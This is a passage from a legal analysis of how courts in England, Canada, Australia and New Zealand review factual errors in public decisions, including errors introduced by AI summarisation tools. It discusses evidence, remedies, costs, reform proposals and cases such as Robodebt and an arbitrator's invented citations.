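Expert evidence is also exceptional. The court admits it only where reasonably necessary, for example to understand a technical subject or to find a serious technical error in the official's reasoning. A judge doesn't need an expert to notice a discrepancy between 2020 and 2022, but may need one to interpret a log or to establish whether the summary in court is the version that the caseworker saw. Sales expects claims about automated systems to depend increasingly on design documents and training manuals, which a solicitor would have to find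 and explain to an expert within the same three months.

### If nobody kept the output

The summary may no longer exist, because a tool could show text on a screen without saving it. Mr Idris, whose letter mentions only "inconsistencies", might then be unable to prove the mistake. The barristers recommended an audit trail that records each step of an asylum decision.

The claimant could ask the judge to infer that the missing summary supported his case. Courts can draw such an inference when a party fails to call a witness who could have given relevant evidence, as the Court of Appeal did in Wisniewski (1998), a medical negligence case. But the claimant first needs some evidence of his own on the point, even if weak. The judge will also want to know why the document is missing. Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone had complained, would be weak evidence of what the summary contained.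 Deletion after the department had received a letter asking it to preserve the summary would look much worse.

This is another reason to make the data request immediately. Once the department has received the request, staff commit a criminal offence if they destroy the data to prevent the person from getting it. They have a defence if the deletion would have happened anyway, so the request should ask the department to suspend any automatic deletion.

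If the summary no longer exists, the department still has to give a candid account of what the caseworker remembers. She may have decided 20 other cases since and remember nothing about this one.

### Lord Sales's proposals

In his November 2025 lecture, Sales suggested three changes that would help with these problems. They are not law, and Sales might decide differently after hearing argument in a case.

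Sales would prefer the duty of candour to begin before a claim, at the pre-action stage, when someone challenges an automated system's decision. Otherwise people may lack the information they need to show an arguable case. The law on when the duty begins is unsettled, and he cites some support for his view in HM (2022). That case concerned the Home Office's secret policy of seizing phones from people who arrived by small boat, which the department had at first denied existed.

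A department would object that it receives far more threats of litigation than claims, and that a full search for every letter would take caseworkers away from cases. This is a fair objection to searching every email, but a weak one to providing a one-page summary that the system has stored under the claimant's reference number.

His second proposal would put a burden of explanation on the public body where there are signs of a systemic problem, but he does not specify how strong those signs must be. The 22 per cent failure rate in the Home Office's own checks looks like such a sign.

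One of his authorities, Abaco (2023), supports the principle that a party should not benefit from keeping quiet about its own affairs, but it does not show a court moving the burden of proof from a claimant to a public body. The Privy Council considered whether a campaign group in the Bahamas should have to put up money to cover its opponents' legal costs. The group said that this would stifle its claim, but gave no information about whether its supporters could pay. It lost on that point because it already had the burden of proving it.

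The proposal is also in tension with A v Home Secretary, another case in the same lecture. Sales notes that the Supreme Court did not want judges to conduct statistical exercises about the risk of unfairness, for which they are poorly equipped. If a department had to explain its system's results, a judge might have to decide whether 22 per cent was too many. The proposal works better if the judge uses the explanation only to decide what probably happened to the particular claimant.

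The third suggestion is that courts should extend the three-month limit more readily. Time limits protect public bodies, and other people who have relied on a decision, from late challenges. A developer who has started building, for example, has a strong interest in certainty, but nobody else has relied on Mr Idris's refusal in that way. Even so, his solicitor should not count on an extension while the Surrey ruling stands.

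It is also unclear how far the proposals cover AI-assisted decisions. Sales defines automated decision-making (ADM) broadly enough to include digital aids that officials use, whereas the 2025 Act covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But Sales refers to challenges to the decision "of an ADM system", and the Home Office would reply that Mr Idris is challenging a caseworker's decision.

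### The presumption that computers work properly

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in a 1999 Act, leaving the common law presumption in its place.

The Post Office scandal discredited the presumption that computers work correctly. Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its data. The people who ran the branches had to point to a fault in a system they could not inspect, while the Post Office failed to disclose problems it knew about. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and in 2024 Parliament quashed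 most of the remaining convictions by statute. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025, but only for criminal proceedings. A reform limited to those proceedings would not change how the presumption applies in judicial review.

The presumption matters less to Mr Idris than it did to the branch managers. It concerns whether a machine was working normally, and a language model can write a false sentence while working as designed. The Home Office could not use the presumption to show that he said 2020, because the transcript is better evidence of what he said.

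The presumption could matter for the logs, which are ordinary computer records. If a log shows that the caseworker had the transcript open for 40 minutes, the judge will presume that the timing is right. Mr Idris would need evidence that it was wrong, such as a second log showing her working on a different case at the same time. The presumption helps him equally if the log shows that she never opened the transcript.

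## What a successful claimant obtains

If Mrs Shah proves that the therapist's assessment never took place, the usual remedy is a quashing order, which sets the refusal aside and leaves her application undecided. The council, not the judge, must then decide again whether to give her a parking badge, and it may refuse again if it has a lawful reason.

Section 31 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows the judge to send the case back with a direction to follow the court's findings, so the council could not rely on the 400-metre walk again. But the judge can replace a decision with their own only if a court or tribunal made it, so they cannot do this for decisions by councils or government departments.

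A quashing order does not normally stop the council from using the same tool to summarise the sixty pages again, and the new summary may contain a different mistake. Mrs Shah's solicitor should ask the council to assign a different official and to show Mrs Shah any new summary before that official relies on it. A judge might not order either step, but a council that has just lost a case has good reason to agree to them.

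The official who decides again will normally consider the facts as they are at that time. This helps Mrs Shah if her back has got worse, but it could hurt an asylum seeker whose country has become safer since the first refusal.

Even so, claimants who win are not usually refused again. In *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (2015), Varda Bondy, Lucinda Platt and Maurice Sunkin followed up judicial reviews from 2010 to 2012 and found that most successful claimants got a real benefit. Those cases had all reached a final hearing, so they were probably stronger than average.

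### If the outcome would have been the same

A claimant who proves a material mistake may still get no remedy. Under section 31(2A) of the 1981 Act, the court must refuse a remedy if it thinks it "highly likely" that the claimant would have got substantially the same result without the unlawful conduct. The only exception is for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before Parliament added this rule in 2015, judges generally refused a remedy on this basis only if the same result was inevitable.

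The claimant has to prove that the mistake was material to how the official actually reasoned. Under section 31(2A), the public body has to persuade the judge what the result would have been without the mistake. If the official relied heavily on the invented walking assessment, the mistake was material. But if a consultant's letter in the same file records that Mrs Shah walks half a mile to work every day without difficulty, the council would still have a strong case that the judge should refuse her a remedy.

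In 2025 a care company proved that the Home Office had made an error but still lost its case. The Home Office had revoked the company's licence to sponsor migrant workers, partly because it had sponsored a woman who could not drive for a job that required driving. UKUS Immigration Law Review's *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge to Sponsor Licence Revocation* reports that Judge Tindal thought it irrational to conclude from this that the vacancy was not genuine. But the Home Office had also relied, as alternative grounds, on the company's failure to comply with its duties as a sponsor and on its inadequate processes. The judge found that the Home Office would very likely have revoked the licence anyway, and he ordered the company to pay £18,000 towards the Home Office's costs.

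When a refusal gives several reasons, the claimant should therefore work out which of them depend on the false fact. Suppose the Home Office disbelieved Mr Idris because the summary put his detention in the wrong year, and added that even if his story were true, he could live safely in another part of his country. The second reason does not depend on the date, so if it is sound, he will probably get no remedy. If the second reason had instead been that he was vague about his escape, the department's position would be weaker, because an official who did not already believe he had lied might have found the same answers clear enough.

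In Haque (2025), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal over a visitor visa because the officer, who had apparently misunderstood a hotel booking, also had serious doubts about the applicant's income and his ties to Bangladesh. Casemine's *Haque v Secretary of State for the Home Department* treats the case as authority that trivial errors are not enough. It also describes the test in E v Home Secretary as requiring a decisive mistake, which is stricter than the test Carnwath set out.

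Section 31(2A) brings judges close to deciding the question they are supposed to leave to officials. To work out what the council would have decided, a judge has to weigh the rest of the evidence on paper, without hearing from Mrs Shah. This is a good reason to apply the rule cautiously where the claimant's honesty is in dispute.

### Orders that take effect later

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 gave judges two further options, which are now in section 29A of the 1981 Act. A suspended quashing order takes effect on a later date, which gives the public body time to correct the problem. A prospective-only order leaves the decision's past effects in place. The court can also attach conditions, as Chambers and Partners note.

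Before choosing either, the judge must consider, among other things, the nature of the error, any harm to good administration, and the interests of people who would gain from an ordinary order or who have relied on the decision. The government originally wanted judges to presume in favour of the new orders where they would offer adequate redress, but Parliament removed that presumption from the Bill.

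A judge would have little reason to use these powers in Mrs Shah's case. Nobody else has relied on her refusal, and a prospective-only order would leave her without a badge for the period she has already lost. The powers matter more when a claimant challenges a policy or system that thousands of other decisions depend on.

### If the public body backs down

A department that expects to lose can withdraw the decision and promise a new one. This often suits the claimant, who gets what a quashing order would have given her, but sooner. Under M v Croydon (2012), she should generally also recover her legal costs if the withdrawal gives her everything she asked for. She should get the terms in writing, including a deadline for the new decision and a promise not to use the false summary in making it.

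The drawback is that no judge then rules on what went wrong. Courts hear cases that no longer matter to the parties only if there is a good reason in the public interest. Saini had such a reason in CHD, where he gave judgment after the ministry had withdrawn its refusal. But the Home Office could properly withdraw every refusal where the claimant had clear proof of a false summary. It would then contest only the weak claims, and the courts might go years without considering the tool. A charity that challenges the policy of not telling claimants about the tools avoids this problem, because the department can end that case only by changing the policy.

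### Damages and compensation

LexisNexis' *Judicial Review Remedies in England and Wales* lists damages among the remedies, but claimants seldom get them. Besides proving that the decision was unlawful, a claimant must show either a wrong for which she could have sued in an ordinary claim or a breach of human rights serious enough that a court considers money necessary. If Mrs Shah spent £600 on taxis while she had no badge, she probably could not recover it in judicial review.

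Detention is the main exception, because locking someone up without lawful authority is a civil wrong in itself. Mr Idris might have a claim for false imprisonment if an official detained him because of a false statement in a summary. But in Lumba (2011), the Home Office had detained foreign prisoners under a secret and unlawful policy, and the Supreme Court awarded only nominal damages because the department could and would have detained them lawfully anyway.

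A person can also claim compensation under data protection law. Article 82 of the UK GDPR covers damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. In Farley (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

The claimant still has to prove a breach. A false sentence about Mr Idris is inaccurate personal data, but the law only requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. The Home Office would point to its instruction to read every transcript. Mr Idris would reply that more than a fifth of summaries failed the department's own checks, and that no rule required caseworkers to compare a summary with its source. He would also have to show that the false sentence caused his distress, which is easier if the official repeated it in the refusal letter.

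Awards for distress alone are usually modest, and the court would not overturn the refusal. But he generally has six years to bring such a claim, so it may still be open to him if he receives the summary too late for judicial review.

### Appeals, reconsideration and ombudsmen

Judicial review is the last resort, and the other routes differ in what they can do about a false fact.

| Route | Who decides | What the person can get | Main weakness |
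|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | An official at the same body | A new decision, sometimes within weeks | The official may rely on the same summary |
| Appeal on the facts | A tribunal | The tribunal's own decision on the evidence | A long wait, and many decisions carry no appeal |
| Ombudsman | An independent investigator | A recommended apology, payment or fresh decision | The ombudsman cannot overturn the refusal |
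| Judicial review | A judge | An order setting the decision aside | The body may lawfully refuse again |

Judicial review is least useful to someone refused a disability benefit. A court would almost certainly tell them to appeal instead. A person refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP) can ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. A successful appellant gets the benefit, usually with arrears. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 67 per cent of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026. Social security cases took 37 weeks on average.

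An asylum appeal offers the same kind of fresh decision, but the chance of success is lower and the wait is longer. In the same quarter, judges allowed 39 per cent of the asylum and protection appeals they decided, and these cases took 72 weeks on average. The high success rates show how much a person gains by having someone look at the facts again. They do not mean that officials made legal errors in all these cases, because appellants can bring new evidence.

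Mr Idris has no appeal, so judicial review is his main protection against being sent back because of a wrong date. He can also ask the tribunal for an order stopping his removal until the case ends, which may matter more to him than anything he wins later.

Mrs Shah has no appeal either, but less is at stake and she has more alternatives. She could apply again with a letter from the therapist's employer, which might get her a badge sooner than a claim would. She could also complain for free to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, normally within 12 months of learning of the problem. The ombudsman can demand the council's documents, including the summary, so she needs much less evidence at the start than a court would expect. Councils nearly always follow its recommendations, although they do not have to.

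A claimant cannot safely try the ombudsman and the court in turn, because an ombudsman's investigation may well last longer than the three months she has to go to court, and the ombudsman will not investigate a matter she has already taken there. The ombudsman is usually the better route for a dispute over a parking badge, but only a court can act quickly enough for a homeless family that a council has turned away.

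### How many claims succeed, and what they cost

The Administrative Court received 1,328 judicial review claims between April and June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. That was 42 per cent more than a year earlier. Smulian (2026), in *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications*, reports that 410 of the claims were against local authorities and 400 against the Home Office. By the time the figures were produced, judges had given permission in 53 of the quarter's claims and refused it in 130. Guy and Tomlinson calculate that there would be 5,260 claims in 2026 if the pace of the first half of the year continued.

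The claims from 2025 give a better picture because more of them have finished. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows how few had reached a full hearing by early 2026:

| Stage | Claims from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Filed | 3,700 |
| Reached the permission stage | 1,400 |
| Eligible for a final hearing | 360 |
| Heard | 100 |
| Claimant won | 23 |
| Public body won | 18 |

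The ministry does not state how the other 59 hearings ended. The table's figure of 23 is not the total number of the 3,700 claimants who got something, because many claims were still under way and the table leaves out claimants who dropped their cases because the public body agreed to decide again. The average of 148 days from filing to a final decision is misleading because it includes only the cases that moved fast enough to finish.

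Mr Idris's claim would go to the Upper Tribunal, which publishes separate figures. The hardest step there is getting permission for a claim to go ahead. Between April and June 2026, the tribunal decided whether to give permission in 1,200 immigration and asylum claims. It initially gave permission in 14 per cent of them, and in another 64 after a further hearing. Claimants won 47 per cent of the 34 cases that it decided after a full hearing.

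The cost deters many people before they reach that stage. Court fees for a claim that goes to a full hearing are roughly £1,000, though people on low incomes can apply for help with them. Legal fees are much higher, and the loser normally pays the winner's as well. The care company's £18,000 covered only the Home Office's costs.

Legal aid is available for many judicial reviews if the claimant has little enough money and a strong enough case. It also largely protects the claimant from paying the other side's costs. However, solicitors are normally paid for their work on the permission application only if the judge grants permission, though there are exceptions, such as when the public body backs down first. A solicitor who suspects that an AI summary was wrong but has not seen it must decide whether to risk working for free. She will be more willing to do so if the refusal letter contains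 a statement that the transcript disproves.

Public bodies can add to the expense by being slow. Rose (October 2026) reported in *High Court penalises government for ignoring litigation deadlines* that the court had criticised government lawyers for repeatedly missing deadlines and asking for more time only afterwards. It ordered the government to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the party receiving them. Such an order covers part of the expense, but it does not make up for the months an asylum seeker spent waiting.

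### Errors repeated across thousands of cases

If about a fifth of the Home Office's summaries are bad enough to fail a check, thousands of people may have one on their file. A ruling for Mr Idris could help them if it decided a point of law, such as that claimants must see their summaries before a refusal, because the Home Office would have to follow it in every case. A finding only that his own summary gave the wrong year would not set aside anyone else's refusal.

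Even a ruling that a whole procedure was unlawful may not reopen past cases. The courts held that fast-track rules for detained asylum seekers' appeals were unlawful because they gave people too little time to prepare. In TN (Vietnam) (2021), the Supreme Court decided that appeal decisions made under an earlier version of the rules were not automatically invalid. Each person had to show that the timetable had made their own appeal unfair. People whose cases were summarised by AI would probably face the same requirement, and most would also be outside the three-month time limit.

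R (A) v Home Secretary (2021) makes it difficult to challenge the system directly. The case concerned guidance to the police on telling members of the public about child sex offenders. The Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to act unlawfully, or if it misstates the law when it ought to state it accurately. The court rejected a test based on the risk of unfairness, partly because, as Sales explains, judges would have no way to tell which risks are unacceptable.

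A court could therefore strike down an instruction to decide asylum claims from the summary alone, but it would probably uphold an instruction to read the transcript too, even if caseworkers did not follow it in practice.

Sales points out that the Administrative Court has no formal procedure for examining a group of claims about the same algorithm. He suggests that judges and lawyers could identify such claims and bring them together, by choosing pilot cases or borrowing techniques from group litigation. This would work well for a scoring system that marks everyone from one country as high-risk, because the same fault affects them all. It is less suited to a generative tool, which may invent an assessment in one case and drop a "not" in the next. Pilot cases could settle what the Home Office must disclose and how it must check the tool, but not whether a particular false sentence led to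 a particular refusal. Claimants waiting for the pilot cases to be decided could also be delayed by a year.

Judges have sometimes declared that the law must prevail even if chaos results, but Sales had difficulty finding a case in which a court made an order that it expected to cause chaos. He suggests that courts may have to devise orders that do justice to the claimant without forcing the public body to scrap an expensive and generally effective system.

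The 2022 Act lets a court delay a quashing order and attach conditions to the delay. Suppose a court found the Home Office's secrecy about its summaries unlawful. It could quash Mr Idris's refusal at once, but delay quashing the wider policy for three months while the department arranged to send people their summaries. As a condition of the delay, it could require a second official to check the transcript before the department removed anyone from the country.

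Without a condition like that, a delayed order would be hard to defend in asylum cases, since a better procedure would come too late for a person already sent back to be tortured. A prospective-only order would be even worse, because it could leave everyone already refused without a remedy. Claimants would also have less reason to sue if only future applicants benefited.

### Proposals for reform

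The Law Commission, the independent agency that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is the body most likely to produce a general reform. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector, and calls the need for a coherent legal framework arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". The project covers systems with varying degrees of human involvement, so it could include AI-assisted decisions. It may lead to a general legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice.

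Although Law Commission staff spoke about the subject at several events, the Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) does not list the project in its table of current public law work, so any legislation is probably years away.

A general statute could settle matters that judges would otherwise decide one case at a time, such as which powers a department may exercise with the help of software. But Parliament is short of time, and the technology changes so quickly that an Act written around summarisation tools could be out of date before it came into force. Such an Act might also protect people harmed by a computer's error better than people harmed by the same error from an official, which would be hard to justify. A good-practice guide would be quicker to write and easier to update, but the government already has one, the AI Playbook, and departments can ignore it without breaking the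 law.

Sales has also raised the idea of an expert commission to which courts could refer suspected faults in an algorithm. It would have the technical knowledge that judges lack and could examine a system's code. But it would be expensive, and most useful for scoring systems. A court can see that a transcript gives the year as 2022 without inspecting GPT-4o's code.

Another approach is to improve the stage before court. The Law Commission has planned a separate project on internal review, through which public bodies decide far more benefits and immigration cases than courts and tribunals do. It wants these reviews to produce correct decisions earlier and help officials learn from their mistakes, and it expects them to have to deal with more automation. The project is paused until the Commission has the resources. The main objection to relying on internal review is that the public body is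 checking its own work, perhaps with the same tool. People may also be too worn out to continue after a second refusal. Requiring the reviewing official to start from the original documents would meet the first objection, though it would use up some of the time the tool had saved.

Parliament could instead give people like Mrs Shah and Mr Idris a right of appeal on the facts. This would help them most, because a tribunal could correct the facts itself, but it is also the hardest option to provide. Tribunals had 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, 16 per cent more than a year earlier, and 156,000 of them were in the immigration and asylum tribunal. An appeal that took two years would do little for someone who needed a parking badge now.

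The cheapest proposal, from the barristers who advised Open Rights Group, is to let claimants see what the tool produced. If the Home Office sent Mr Idris his summary before deciding, he could correct the date in a single letter. Officials would have to read thousands of replies, some about harmless wording, and decisions would take longer. The department could limit this by allowing seven days and asking only for factual corrections. Some people would need an interpreter or a solicitor to respond, and those without either would benefit least. Many of the others could get the error corrected at that stage and would not need to go to court.

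## How Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India review factual errors

Courts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India inherited judicial review from England, but they now treat factual mistakes differently. New Zealand courts recognise a ground of review for factual error much like the English one. Canadian judges ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence. Indian judges look mainly at whether the official considered the material and gave a fair hearing. Australian judges leave most factual errors to a tribunal.

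### Canada: reasonableness and the evidence

Canada's Federal Court reviews decisions by federal bodies under section 18.1(4) of the Federal Courts Act, which Meurrens Law's *Grounds for Judicial Review* sets out. Paragraph (d) lets the court intervene if a body based its decision on a wrong finding of fact that it made perversely, capriciously or without regard for the material before it. In Kibale v Transport Canada, the Federal Court of Appeal set three conditions for this: the finding must be truly wrong, the body must have made it capriciously or without regard to the evidence, and the decision must be based on it.

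Unlike the English test, these conditions do not require the fact to be uncontentious or the claimant to be blameless. But a court cannot use them to overturn a decision in which the official carefully weighed conflicting evidence and reached the wrong answer.

The leading modern authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019), in which an official had cancelled the citizenship of the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies. Judges now normally ask whether a decision is reasonable, even on questions of law. The evidence, earlier court rulings and the parties' arguments all limit what an official can reasonably decide. For example, an official required to apply an existing tax system cannot apply a "fictitious" one instead. A court may also find a decision unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood or ignored the evidence, but it will not weigh the evidence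 again. Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* adds that the applicant must show the decision was unreasonable and that the judge should begin with the official's own reasons.

Under the Federal Court's decision in Cepeda-Gutierrez (1998), the more important the evidence that an official's reasons fail to mention, the more readily the court will infer that the official disregarded it.

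In November 2026 the court dealt with an invented source in Horvath v Canada. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that a tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division, had taken away a man's refugee status over a Hungarian conviction for harassing his ex-partner. He said the police force he used to work for had made up the charges. When deciding whether harassment was a "serious" crime, the tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was, but no Federal Court judgment contains that sentence.

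Judge Angus Grant sent the case back because the tribunal had quoted a "phantom" decision on the pivotal question and had made other errors. He would have overlooked a missing citation or an accurate paraphrase. Nobody argued that AI was involved. The man's lawyer thinks the tribunal carelessly misread the case law, and the tribunal's parent body says it tells members not to use AI in their decisions. As with the missing Moroccan policy note in Britain, the judge did not need to know where the error came from.

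### Software in Canadian immigration refusals

Much of the Canadian litigation about software concerns Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays immigration files so that officers can read them quickly. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI for decision-making and never recommends a result. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes how applicants who objected to Chinook have fared.

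In Haghshenas (2023), the applicant argued that software had helped refuse him a work permit. He lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the judge held that the use of AI does not settle whether a decision is reasonable. In Raja (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that the Chinook software had made the officer overlook anything. Two other applicants won that year without proving anything about the tool. In Safarian, the officer's reasons were mostly stock phrases and did not make sense. In Khosravi, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's detailed explanation of her study plan.

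Khosravi is the closest of these cases to Mr Idris's. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused the error, but Karas and Asadi read the ruling to mean that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. An AI summary that leaves out nine days in police detention gives the officer such a view.

Applicants may still struggle to see what the officer saw. In Mehrara (2024), the applicants asked for the court record to include the officer's working notes from Chinook, the risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Justice Battista refused because he could decide the case from the applicants' evidence and the officer's reasons. The applicants won because the reasons did not match the evidence. That approach is less helpful to someone whose refusal letter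 gives vague reasons, because the error may be visible only in the tool's output. Karas and Asadi note that Battista did caution that routinely deleting such material may not be best practice.

A refusal in February 2026 did involve generative AI. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University, had applied for permanent residence. Powell (2026), in *Immigration Corner*, describes a refusal letter that listed her duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work she had never done or claimed to do. In the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and said that an officer had verified the content. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked for reconsideration, so no court had to rule.

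She would have had a strong case under the Kibale conditions, because nothing in her application supported the finding and the refusal depended on it. The department says officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. But an officer who adopts an invented job description has let the tool affect the decision, even if the department distinguishes between reviewing an application and deciding it.

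As in England, a successful applicant usually gets only a new decision. A lawyer named Koltun told CJME about an Afghan refugee who was refused twice. The court set aside the first refusal because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The second refusal copied the reasons from the first and repeated the error. The client then waited more than a year and a half without getting a date for a new hearing.

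The court can also refuse a remedy if the error made no difference. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach*, reports a case in which the applicants were treated unfairly but lost because their arguments would not have changed the decision.

### An arbitrator's invented authorities

The fullest Canadian ruling on false AI citations by a decision-maker concerns a private arbitrator. Osman, a Quebec care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because Osman had missed a 90-day deadline. The arbitrator's award relied on one article and several rulings. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court found that none of these sources existed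 and annulled the award.

The health authority had argued that, without an expert, the judge could not find that the arbitrator had used AI, or even that the rulings did not exist. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard of proof applied. He did not need an expert to find that the cited rulings did not exist, because anyone who looked up the citation numbers in the award would find unrelated cases.

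Sheehan could not annul the award merely because it was wrong in law, since Quebec allows only a short list of grounds for annulment. He relied on the rule that an arbitrator must follow the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover only as they write that their first impression was wrong. Since every authority supporting the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

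The arbitrator has given a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he did not check. If so, he was careless but did not let the tool decide. Sheehan's other point, that the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked more closely at the case law, would still hold.

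Sheehan thought a false reference might not be fatal if the use of AI had been minimal or had concerned a less important issue. He also left open what should happen in judicial review, where a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a procedural breach.

The ban on delegation applies to officials too. Sheehan took part of it from a Supreme Court of Canada case about bodies that exercise statutory powers. But some of his reasoning depends on arbitration. A visa applicant does not choose her officer as parties choose an arbitrator, and departments share work among staff in ways that those parties have not agreed to. An incomplete summary is also weaker evidence of delegation than a set of invented judgments, because a human who summarises 50 pages may leave something out too.

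An applicant challenging an official may not need the delegation argument. The judge could not review the arbitrator's mistakes of law, but an official's mistakes can make a decision unreasonable, as in Horvath. ARIHQ may be more useful for getting information. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that where a decision contains obvious AI fabrications, a court could require the decision-maker to explain how they used the tool, including the prompts. This goes further than Mehrara, and the piece discusses no ruling that has ordered such an explanation.

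### Australia: a narrow role for the courts

Australian judges are much less willing to correct factual errors. In Waterford (1987), Justice Brennan of the High Court, Australia's highest court, wrote that "there is no error of law simply in making a wrong finding of fact". Australian courts have not adopted the ground of review in E v Home Secretary. They take a strict view of the constitutional separation between judges and the executive, so they leave the merits of a decision to whoever Parliament chose to make it.

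There are a few exceptions. A court decides for itself whether a jurisdictional fact (the Australian name for a precedent fact) exists. In Enfield (2000), the High Court held that the judge had to decide whether a proposed waste plant counted as "special industry", because that affected whether the planning authority could approve it. A court can also set aside a finding that no evidence supports.

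The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 made the second exception a statutory ground for reviewing many federal decisions. Under section 5(1)(h), an applicant can argue that there was no evidence or other material to justify the decision. Section 5(3) also requires the applicant to show either that the law required the official to establish a particular matter and there was no evidence from which the official could reasonably have done so, or that the official based the decision on a particular fact that did not exist.

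The second option suits a fabricated source. If a federal agency had refused Mrs Shah a disability payment because of the walking assessment that never took place, she could prove that the official had relied on a fact that did not exist. In Curragh (1992), the Federal Court accepted that such a fact need not be the only reason for the decision if it was a necessary link in the reasoning. The agency might reply that the AI summary was itself "material" that justified the refusal. The wording of the Act does not rule out this argument, but it would be weak if the summary had no source for the statement.

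The ground is less useful if the official gave several independent reasons. In Rajamanikkam (2002), a tribunal disbelieved an asylum seeker for several reasons, some of them factually wrong. The High Court let the decision stand because it was not satisfied that the tribunal had based its decision on the mistakes.

The 1977 Act no longer covers most migration decisions, so asylum seekers have to prove a jurisdictional error, meaning one serious enough to take the decision outside the official's legal authority. Ignoring important evidence can qualify. In SZRKT (2013), a tribunal doubted a man's account of his studies without considering the university transcript that supported it, and the Federal Court held that this was a jurisdictional error. The error must also be material, but the High Court held in LPDT (2024) that the applicant has to show only a realistic possibility that the decision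 could have been different without the error.

In Australia, merits review partly makes up for the courts' limited role in reviewing facts. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024, can re-examine the evidence and replace the original decision with the "correct or preferable" one. Merits review, like an appeal on the facts in Britain, is available only where a statute provides for it.

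A 2018 automation case raised the question of what counts as a decision. A tax officer had entered Mr Pintarich's details into a computer template, which produced a letter that appeared to let him settle his debt with a lump sum. The officer did not read the letter before it went out, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not record a decision about the interest, because nobody had considered the matter and reached a conclusion.

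That ruling hurt Mr Pintarich, who wanted to rely on the letter. But a person who received an AI-generated refusal that no official had read might use the ruling to argue that the official had not yet made a decision. The dissenting judge, Justice Kerr, thought that the law had to adapt to decisions made without the traditional human thought process. It would be awkward if an agency could disown any automated letter it regretted.

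### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used a simple calculation, not a generative tool. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while she was on benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$26,000 was correct, but averaging it to A$1,000 a fortnight led to the false inference that she had hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She had correctly reported earning nothing in those fortnights.

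The department then asked her to explain the discrepancy. If she could not, perhaps because she no longer had her old payslips, it raised a debt based on the average. This effectively made her prove that she owed nothing, when the law required the department to have evidence that she owed money.

Merits review exposed the problem but did not stop the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that the average did not prove a debt. He and other members set aside debts in individual cases, and the department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people in the same position could not easily find out about these rulings.

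The department could also prevent court rulings by cancelling or reducing debts. When Madeleine Masterton sued, it cancelled her debt. Deanna Amato's case could continue even though the department had cut her debt almost to nothing, because she was also claiming interest on a tax refund it had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded her case. It accepted that it had no adequate evidence of the debt, so the decision that she owed the money was invalid.

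When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million, which it agreed to refund, and it also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

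Every debt based on averaging had the same flaw, so once the government accepted in one case that averaging was not enough evidence, it could hardly defend the others. A ruling about one AI summary would not undermine other decisions in this way. The scheme is also a strong argument for publishing tribunal decisions and for checking what happens when many people win individually against the same system.

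### New Zealand: mistake of fact since 1980

New Zealand's leading case on mistake of fact also concerned a misleading summary. In Daganayasi v Minister of Immigration (1980), a Fijian woman faced deportation although her New Zealand-born child had a rare illness. A medical adviser's report misled the minister about a specialist's opinion of the child, and nobody showed the mother the report. The Court of Appeal quashed the minister's decision.

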